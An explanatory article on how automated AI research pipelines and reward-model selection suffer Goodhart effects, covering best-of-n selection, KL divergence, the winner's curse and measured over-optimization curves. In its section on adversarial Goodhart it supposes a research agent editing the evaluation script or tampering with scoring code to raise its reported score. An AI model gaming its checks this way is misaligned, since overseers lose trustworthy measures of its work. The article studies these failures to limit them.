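# Limiting selection pressure on scores that stand in for research value

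## How automated research pipelines select, and where selection can be limited

An automated research pipeline is a software system, usually based on large language models, that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, and sometimes writes the paper, all with little human help. It produces many more candidates than anyone could follow up, so it scores them, keeps those with high scores and discards the rest, often dozens of times in a single run.

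A laboratory or funder wants research with high true value, which is roughly what the work turns out to be worth to the people who rely on it. A pipeline cannot observe true value when it has to choose, so it uses a proxy score that it can compute immediately, such as a model's accuracy on a set of images, a grade from an AI reviewer or a prediction of future citations. If the proxy score is any good, candidates with high scores will on average be better than candidates with low ones. But a system that searches hard for high scores also finds candidates that score well for other reasons, such as luck, a quirk in the measurement or tampering.

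Researchers can build better scores, or they can rely less on the score they have, for instance by generating fewer candidates, stopping the search earlier or choosing at random among those that score well. Weaker selection also loses some real quality, so whether it helps overall depends on how the score fails.

### One pipeline, step by step

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university groups, automates machine learning research from idea to reviewed paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Both begin by building an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. In the version that starts from human-written code, the language model also grades its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. A literature search then removes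 ideas that are too similar to published work.

The more open-ended version runs its experiments as a tree search. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its plan, script, results and plots. The system picks several nodes at a time and creates children from them, either by repairing a script that crashed or by refining one that worked. Among working nodes, it starts with those that another language model judges most promising, based on performance metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings, carrying out the main research agenda, and running ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model compares all the leaves of the tree and chooses one as the root of the next stage. The system drops the other branches.

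Later stages build on the prototype that looked best in the first stage, even if it looked best because of a lucky random seed. The system can partly guard against this by rerunning an experiment with several seeds and reporting the mean and spread.

Once the experiments end, the system writes the paper and passes it to an Automated Reviewer, which produces five separate reviews and merges them into a decision to accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On papers that postdate its training data, the Automated Reviewer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66 per cent, the same as human reviewers had reached in a consistency experiment at another conference. But it accepted about 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, against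 17 per cent for the human reviewers, who were judging a different pool of papers. This leniency matters more for a pipeline than for a conference, because a pipeline can keep writing papers until one passes. If errors are independent from paper to paper, a pipeline that submits five papers that deserve rejection has about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

For a trial at an ICLR workshop, the researchers picked out the most promising outputs by hand at every stage. They submitted three manuscripts, which they chose for fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and correct formatting. One received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70 per cent of submissions. The other two scored too low, and the researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

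Yamada and colleagues also report that papers get higher grades from the Automated Reviewer as the tree search runs more experiments. Because the tree search does not select on that grade, the increase is some evidence of real improvement, but the grade is still a proxy for research value.

### Other systems and what they score

Pipelines differ mostly in how they decide what to try next. To isolate that decision, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks in *FML-bench*, giving each agent the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run.

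Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is a greedy hill-climber. It holds one version of a program, tries a change, and keeps the change only if the score strictly improves. In its original setting, the score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well a small language model predicts text outside its training data. The agent may edit the training script but not the data preparation or evaluation code (techntrek, 2026).

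Tree-search agents keep many versions of a program. AIDE usually improves the best-scoring program that runs, but with a set probability it repairs a random broken one instead. AIRA divides its effort between promising branches and little-explored ones, a method also used in game-playing programs. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search, maintains several separate populations of programs and generates new programs from existing ones, taking 70 per cent of these parents from an archive of top scorers. All three agents score programs by the task's validation metric, such as classification accuracy.

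A tournament can rank research ideas before anyone runs an experiment. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), Google's Co-Scientist compares hypotheses in pairs, runs simulated scientific debates between the top-ranked ones, and converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A high rating means that a language model judged the hypothesis more convincing than its rivals. Some of the chosen drug candidates for a form of leukaemia later underwent in vitro laboratory tests, which provided a check from outside the tournament. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that success in such tests shows only that the system generated candidates with in vitro support in expert-guided settings, which falls well short of a broader scientific discovery.

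### The basic terms

Suppose a pipeline is searching for a better way to train an image classifier, and each candidate is a training script. A script's true value, V, is how much it would help people who later train classifiers on their own data. Its proxy score, S, is accuracy on a validation set, a batch of images outside the training data that the pipeline uses repeatedly to decide which script to keep. A held-out set is another batch, used only after the search to score the finished script, ideally once. Held-out accuracy is still not V, since those images usually come from the same source as the rest, but the search could not overfit to them.

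FML-bench shows each agent only validation scores, then tests the program with the best validation score once on held-out data. The average gap between validation and held-out improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045 across agents, while the average held-out improvement ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. Zou and colleagues report the gap as an absolute difference, so it doesn't show how often validation scores overstated the selected program's improvement.

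The reference distribution is the mix of scripts that the generator produces before any selection. Best-of-n, the simplest way to select from it, draws n scripts, trains a classifier with each, and keeps the one with the highest S, so there is no selection when n = 1.

Selection pressure is how strongly the choice depends on the proxy score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, model it as a threshold: the selector admits only candidates that score at least c, and raising c raises the pressure. In practice one can count the candidates, or count how many times the search consults the score. A third measure, KL divergence, compares the probability Q(x) of each candidate x under the reference distribution with its probability P(x) after selection:

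D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

If the generator is equally likely to propose each of ten research ideas, choosing among them at random gives a divergence of 0. Choosing evenly between the two with the highest scores gives ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and always choosing the top one gives ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For best-of-n without ties, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, so it grows slowly compared with the number of candidates. The measure also works when there is no n, such as when developers train the generator itself on the score.

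### Four ways in which selection spoils a score

In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The worst outcome is over-optimization, where further selection raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that produce Goodhart effects.

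Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the score. If S equals V plus a random error, selecting for high S selects for both high V and lucky errors. A pipeline that trains one unchanged script 500 times with different random seeds will get 500 slightly different accuracies, and the highest will look like progress. This is the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring candidate tends to be worth less than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the top scorer still has the highest expected value, so weaker selection would not help, and the pipeline only overestimates how good its choice is. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value,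 the correlation between score and value turns negative among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and its target no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy was fitted only to ordinary cases. The evidence for the Automated Reviewer, for example, comes from conference submissions by human authors, so it provides little information about a paper that a long search has shaped to an unusually high grade. The relationship itself can also change. Suppose 3 per cent of the labels in a validation set are wrong. A perfect classifier then scores 97 per cent. Up to that point a higher score usually indicates a better model, but a model that scores 99 per cent must be reproducing some of the errors.

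Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the score without raising the value it stands in for. Careful researchers tend to include many ablation tables, so the number of tables may predict quality, but a pipeline that adds tables to please a reviewer raises its score without making the research more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models under selection by a learned score, uses answer length as its example. If informative answers happen to be long, the learned score may come to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal Goodhart from the other kinds by whether there is an intervention. Picking among finished papers is only selection, whereas rewriting a paper after reading its review is an intervention, and many pipelines do both.

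The last kind, adversarial Goodhart, requires an agent with aims of its own. A research agent that developers reward for reported accuracy may find it easier to edit the evaluation script than to improve the classifier. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story of colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure this kind because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and it warned that its curves might not hold for stronger models.

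*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online essay, objects that the scheme's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that its regressional category does not resemble what the original law was about. The second objection has some practical importance, because under simple noise higher scores still tend to indicate greater research value, so a remedy designed for collapse may be applied to a harmless case.

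In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that the four kinds of failure tend to appear in a rough order as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without experimental evidence. Part of their reasoning is that extremal failures can be invisible while selection is weak, and that a search finds candidates that work against it only once it is powerful enough. If they are right, the fact that a score worked well for selecting among 20 candidates gives little assurance that it will work among 2,000. The number of candidates is a poor guide to the risk of adversarial failure, however, because a capable agent with access to the scoring code could tamper with it on its first attempt.

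### Where a limit can act

The practical question is which limits on selection raise the true value of what a pipeline chooses, and under what conditions. A falling proxy score cannot settle it, because almost any limit will lower the proxy score. An answer needs some measure closer to V that the search did not use, such as a held-out set, a replication or the judgement of experts. There are five places to apply a limit:

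- The number of candidates. A pipeline can draw ten scripts for an idea instead of a thousand.
- The length of the search. The last two stages of The AI Scientist run until the computing budget is gone, and an earlier stop would leave fewer rounds in which to build on high scorers.
- The information that the score returns. Agents in FML-bench receive the validation metric after every successful experiment. A designer could round it, or tell the agent only whether a change passed.
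- The sharpness of the choice. Always taking the top scorer is the sharpest rule. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction, and OpenEvolve already draws a fifth of its parents at random.
- What the pipeline rewards. It can keep the best candidate of each kind, or favour candidates unlike the earlier ones, so that a high score is no longer the only way to survive.

Limiting selection at one stage can leave plenty of pressure at others. A pipeline that picks the best of ten at each of four successive stages looks restrained at each one, but its KL divergence over the whole sequence of choices is 5.6 nats, about the same as a single best-of-740 selection.

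## What picking the top score does to true value

Best-of-n selects by score alone, so its effect on true value depends on g(s) = E[V | S = s], the average true value of candidates with score s. The winner's expected true value is the average of g over the distribution of winning scores. Drawing more candidates shifts that distribution toward higher scores, which improves the winner on average if g rises over the whole range of scores but can make it worse if g falls at high scores.

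### Normal errors

Measure V and S in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then V = rS + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. The pipeline chooses on S alone, so Z still averages zero for the winner, and

E[V of the winner] = r · m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. This maximum is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. With r = 0.5, the winner is therefore worth 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62 standard deviations more than an average candidate. The first ten candidates bring 0.77, the next 90 bring 0.48, and the next 900 bring only 0.37. The winner can also be a dud: at n = 100 it is worse than an average candidate about 8 per cent of the time.

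A score has a correlation of 0.5 with true value when it equals true value plus an independent error with three times the variance of true value. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of 2. The winner among 100 candidates has an average score of about 5.0 and an average true value of 1.25. The average overstatement grows with the number of candidates, from 2.3 at ten to 4.9 at 1,000, but adding candidates never lowers the winner's average true value.

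That last conclusion holds even if true values aren't normally distributed. As long as the errors are normal, are independent of true value, and have the same variance for every candidate, a higher score always shifts the odds towards higher true values, so g rises throughout.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large. If a score is the true value plus an error, and the error has the heavier tail, an extremely high score is nearly always due to a very large error.

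*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that extreme selection on a score can end up no better than choosing at random. Write the score as S = V + X, where V is true value and X is error independent of V. Suppose that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. Then, as the threshold t rises, the average true value of candidates scoring at least t approaches the average for all candidates. The result also applies to picking the best of n candidates because, given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the distribution of candidates that beat that score, and the runner-up's score rises without limit as n grows.

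The decline can begin early. In a small example, half of a generator's ideas are good and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Each score is the idea's worth plus an independent error that is at least 1 and exceeds any x > 1 with probability 1/x². Of the ideas that score above 2, 80 per cent are good, compared with 55 per cent of those above 10 and barely more than half of those above 100. Best-of-n picks a good idea 50 per cent of the time at n = 1. That rises to a peak of 73 per cent at n = 4, then falls to 68 per cent at n = 10, 57 per cent at n = 100 and 52 per cent at n = 1,000. This error distribution is extreme (its variance is infinite), and with milder tails the peak would come later.

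Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse, that the winner's true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger if two conditions hold. First, true value must have no upper limit. Second, as t grows, the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 must become negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t, which is true of normal errors.

A score with an upper bound, such as accuracy, cannot have a heavy upper tail in the strict sense. Heavy tails are a greater danger with open-ended scores, such as speed-ups or predicted citations. A designer could clip those scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn against clipping where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Clipping a trading program's profits, for example, would leave it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. The same caution may apply to research, where a few results can be worth far more than the rest and true value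 may not have the lighter tail that the theorem requires.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are language models trained to predict human preferences. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, and its scores were roughly normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that its errors are light-tailed. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that strong selection on such models can lower true value. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true value are not independent, and the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

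### A few flawed candidates with very high scores

Suppose that one training script in 1,000 accidentally trains on the validation images. Such a script beats every sound one on validation accuracy, and it misleads anyone who relies on the result, so give it a true value of −1. Sound scripts follow the normal model with r = 0.5. If the share of flawed scripts is e, a draw of n contains none of them with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and the winner is then worth 0.5 · m(n) on average. Otherwise a flawed script wins. The winner's expected true value is therefore

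(1 − e)ⁿ · [1 + 0.5 · m(n)] − 1.

With e = 0.001, this is 0.75 at n = 10, peaks at about 1.04 near n = 80, and falls to 0.53 by n = 500. At n = 1,000 it is −0.04, slightly worse than a random pick. The winning score keeps rising as n grows, so raising n past the peak is over-optimization as defined earlier.

The position of the peak depends heavily on the share of flawed scripts. It is at n = 13 if one script in 100 is flawed and close to n = 600 if one in 10,000 is. A laboratory will rarely know this share. If it checks 100 scripts by hand and finds no flaws, the true share could still be as high as 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would put the peak at n = 6.

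All of this can happen without heavy tails, because the flawed scripts only need to score a little above the best sound ones. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds doesn't reveal the flaw, because a script that trains on the validation images scores well with every seed.

### How much selection n candidates amount to

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n has a short derivation. Replace each candidate's score with its rank u, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores lower. A random candidate's rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore makes a candidate of rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of that factor:

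D = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. The result is 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* notes that 10 nats would take around 60,000 candidates.

The formula's derivation assumes that no two candidates tie and that the generator never produces the same candidate twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when the generator has finitely many possible outputs, though many papers have used it as if it were always exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better one every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n.

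Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 100, this bound guarantees an error below 0.02 nats only if no output is likelier than about one in a million. Long programs should easily meet that condition. A generator that keeps proposing the same few research ideas will not, and a pipeline that draws 100 of its ideas selects less strongly than the formula indicates.

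*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true values are normally distributed, selection with a divergence of K nats can raise expected true value by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats, so it can gain at most 3.44 standard deviations. With a perfect score it would gain 3.24, so no other rule with the same divergence could do much better. With r = 0.5 it would gain half as much.

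Aouad and colleagues add a second ceiling for scores trained on M comparisons between pairs of outputs. The gain cannot exceed √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the share of outputs relevant to a task. If p = 1 and M = 1,000, selection beyond about 7.6 nats cannot raise this limit. The normal model with a fixed r overestimates the gain here, because a fixed r means the score stays equally informative however far selection goes.

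A cap on KL divergence sometimes protects less than a cap on n. Best-of-n can make a candidate at most n times as likely as before, so if one script in 1,000 is flawed, best-of-100 selects a flawed script at most a tenth of the time. Training the generator on the score has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores have heavy tails, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. Its average true value can then be about the same as before training.

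### The winner's curse and how to correct it

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the overstatement for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that works for any distribution of errors, provided that each score is unbiased, meaning right on average before anyone selects. Let a be the top scorer and b the candidate that is truly best. Then

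S(a) − V(a) ≥ S(a) − V(b) ≥ S(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a scored at least as high as b. The right-hand side averages zero because b is the best candidate whatever the scores are. So the winner's overstatement, on the left-hand side, averages zero or more.

The curse is worse when the candidates are closer in true value. In examples from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is then too high by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. Spacing three options one standard deviation apart reduces the average overstatement to 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally published this figure as 0.22, but corrected it in 2007 because of a faulty simulation. Even at that spacing, the top scorer is the best option only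 73 per cent of the time. Errors that all candidates share do less harm. If a validation set is easier for every script, all the scores rise together and the choice doesn't change.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. If true values are normal with mean μ and variance τ², and errors are normal with variance σ², the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

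μ + k(S − μ), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Multiplying the score by k, the fraction of its variance that comes from true value, shrinks it towards the mean. In the example with r = 0.5, the error variance is three times the variance of true value, so k is one quarter. The winning score among 100 candidates averages 5.0, so the winner's true value averages 1.25.

When every candidate has the same k, shrinking leaves their order unchanged, so the pipeline makes the same choice but reports a more accurate estimate of its value. When some scores are noisier than others, the order can change. Suppose that scores measure improvement over a baseline, with μ = 0 and τ = 1, and that a single training run has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Script A improves by 3 in its only run. Script B improves by an average of 2 over 16 runs, which cuts its error to 0.5. Shrinking gives A an estimate of 0.6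 (k = 0.2) and B an estimate of 1.6 (k = 0.8), so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

When raw scores differ in reliability, g can even fall over some range as the score rises. If half the candidates have exact scores and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, candidates that score 2 are worth 0.82 on average, while candidates that score 3 are worth only 0.44, because most candidates with a score of 3 come from the noisy half. A cap might help a little, but shrinking each score by its own k corrects for the difference in reliability and keeps all the candidates.

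Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the candidates' own scores help to set the prior. A pipeline can do a rough version of this. If scores have a variance of 4 and repeated runs of a single script have a variance of 3, the variance between the scripts themselves is about 1. Mudd and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments, give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, partly to make the result less sensitive to the choice of prior. But this kind of shrinkage corrects only for noise. The script that trained on the validation images has a high, repeatable score, so it keeps nearly all of its advantage.

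### Whether fresh data removes the bias

Data splitting does not require a prior. The pipeline chooses a winner on one part of the data and measures it once on another, as with a held-out set. Luck in the first part then does not affect the second measurement, so the new score is unbiased for whatever it measures.

However, splitting the data makes the choice worse, because each part holds less data. If all the error in the example with r = 0.5 comes from limited data, using half the data to choose doubles the error variance and lowers r to 0.38. The winner among 100 candidates then has an average true value of 0.95 instead of 1.25.

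Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found the same tension in simulated experiments with several treatments. They separate the bias in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen treatment is than the truly best one. Cross-fitting, a form of data splitting in which the parts swap roles, gave the least bias when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected estimate gave the least bias when they differed widely. The uncorrected estimate also gave the least regret whenever the treatments differed at all. A laboratory that wants the best script should therefore choose using all its validation data, and obtain a separate held-out set if it also wants to know how good the script is.

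In some settings, splitting does not remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven decisions. All but two estimated the gain with a predictive model of what would have happened under other decisions. A common defence is to train one model for choosing and another, on separate data, for evaluating. Bastani and colleagues show that this works only if the models' predictions are unbiased, which is a strong assumption. A model that is too simple will be wrong in the same places however much data it gets, and flexible models are also biased because developers restrain them to prevent overfitting. The optimizer then picks decisions that the models overrate. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, built so that no policy could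 beat random assignment, model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent.

In a research pipeline, it matters a lot whether the second score is a measurement or a prediction. Measuring accuracy on fresh images removes the part of the winner's curse that comes from luck with the first set. A second AI reviewer's grade is a prediction, and it will repeat the first reviewer's mistake if both overrate the same style of paper, even if they share no training data.

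None of these corrections requires fewer candidates. When errors are normal and equally noisy, capping the search at 10 candidates instead of 1,000 loses 0.85 standard deviations of true value, and the only benefit is less computing. Among the three models, a cap raises true value only if the errors have heavier tails than true value does, or if a few flawed candidates outscore the sound ones. The winning score rises with n in all three, so a laboratory can tell which model applies only by checking the true value of its winners at several levels of selection.

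## Measured curves of over-optimization in language models

To observe over-optimization directly, researchers need the true value of thousands of candidates, and paying people to judge that many is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense by using a large reward model instead of people to judge the candidates. Later studies have either copied this design or used problems with checkable answers.

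### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the score from their 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true value. They generated pairs of answers to everyday instructions and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to supply the proxy scores. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured those answers' gold scores in standard deviations from the average answer.

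They selected in two ways: by best-of-n, and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator so that it produces answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods the average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference distribution, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

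Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The usual answer is a sponge, so the gold model was also wrong to score the pothole definition highest.

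### Where the best-of-n curve peaks

The constant α is the gain per unit of d while selection is weak, and β determines how quickly further selection stops helping. In the normal model with a fixed correlation r, the gain grows almost in proportion to d, with a slope of about r√2, and never declines, so β = 0 in this model. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the proxy score's steeper slope to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. This is an interpretation, since their experiment does not separate the two mechanisms.

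The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β).

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Since d² is the KL divergence, and the divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1 for large n, the peak comes at about

n* = exp(1 + α²/(4β²)).

The paper plots α and β but does not list their values, so the values used here, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, are illustrative. With these values, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147. The winner's average gold score is 0.80 there, compared with 0.67 at n = 10, 0.76 at n = 1,000 and 0.53 at n = 60,000.

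The exponential makes n* very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. If β were 0.16 instead of 0.20, the peak would move from 147 candidates to about 1,400, although its height would rise only from 0.80 to 1.00. A laboratory could therefore easily misjudge n* by a factor of ten. The curve is flat near its peak, though, and missing it loses only β(d − d*)². In the example, using a fifteenth of the ideal number of candidates loses 0.13 standard deviations, and using fifteen times the ideal number loses 0.07. The gold score would not fall back to zero until n reached about 24 million. This gentle decline is specific to the formula; in the earlier example with one flawed script in 1,000, the whole gain was gone by n = 1,000.

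For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of βd*.

### What moves the peak

β falls smoothly as proxies get larger, roughly following the logarithm of the number of parameters. More comparisons also help, though less regularly. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

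Using a better generator barely changed how much selection on the proxy was possible before answers got worse. Gao and colleagues compared only two generator sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from selection, but answer quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in gold score, so the researchers advise against using KL to compare the two methods. They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the training reward as the generator moves away from the reference distribution. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

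Renewing the proxy should help more. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. Every round then starts on the steep part of the curve, and the formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up to d, and the researchers did not test it.

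### How much selection a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of comparison data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. This law combines the two ceilings given earlier, √(2K) and √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the share of relevant responses.

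The proof of the first ceiling starts from a selector that picks responses at random, so the true values of its picks follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. To do better, a selector has to choose good responses more often than the reference distribution produces them, which increases its KL divergence from that distribution. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by x standard deviations requires a divergence of exactly x²/2 nats, and the proof shows that no other way of raising the average by that amount requires less. A selector limited to K nats can therefore raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even if its score measures true value perfectly.

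The second ceiling comes from the number of comparisons, M, and does not depend on KL. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The model assumes that the true values of responses are independent, so the comparisons contain no information about responses outside the data, and choosing one of these gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from responses that are both in the data and relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. Even with their exact true values, a selector could do no better than take the best of them. The best of m independent normal draws averages at most √(2 ln m), which gives the second ceiling once the proof allows for the random number of relevant responses and for prompts with none.

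Whichever ceiling is lower limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. For n candidates, K is about ln n − 1, so the two ceilings meet at about n = e(1 + 2pM), and n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, the guarantee that some selector achieves a gain of this order stops improving at K = ln(p√(2M)), where n grows only with the square root of M. With p = 1 and M = 300,000, the first calculation gives about 1.6 million candidates and the second about 2,100. Ten times as many comparisons would justify between three and ten times as many candidates, but the theory doesn't determine how many to start with.

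More data also helps little. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). For the larger proxies, the tests favoured √(log M). When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the law still explained around 95 or 96 per cent of the variation.

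The fit is better evidence for the law's shape than for its explanation. The test prompts were new, so none of the responses to them appeared in the comparisons. Taken literally, the model implies that the proxies should have learned nothing about those responses. Real reward models generalize to unfamiliar text, and p is a rather crude stand-in for that generalization. The law also describes the height of the peak, and the researchers fitted no corresponding law for the n at which the peak occurs. Their ceilings level off as K grows, so the decline itself has to come from flaws in the proxy that the theorem does not describe.

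### Same candidates, different peaks

Researchers can check answers to mathematics and coding problems automatically, so they can measure the curve without a gold model. Best-of-n then succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when wrong answers take over. If a group's scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n has a score of about μ + σ√(2 ln n). Correct answers win at first if they have the higher mean, but wrong answers eventually overtake them if their scores are more spread out. With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, the crossover comes at roughly

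n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose correct answers score 1 higher on average than wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover is near n = 260 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, but near n = 23 if it is 1.4. Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on a dataset with 10,000 responses per problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy declined at high n in some settings and kept improving in others.

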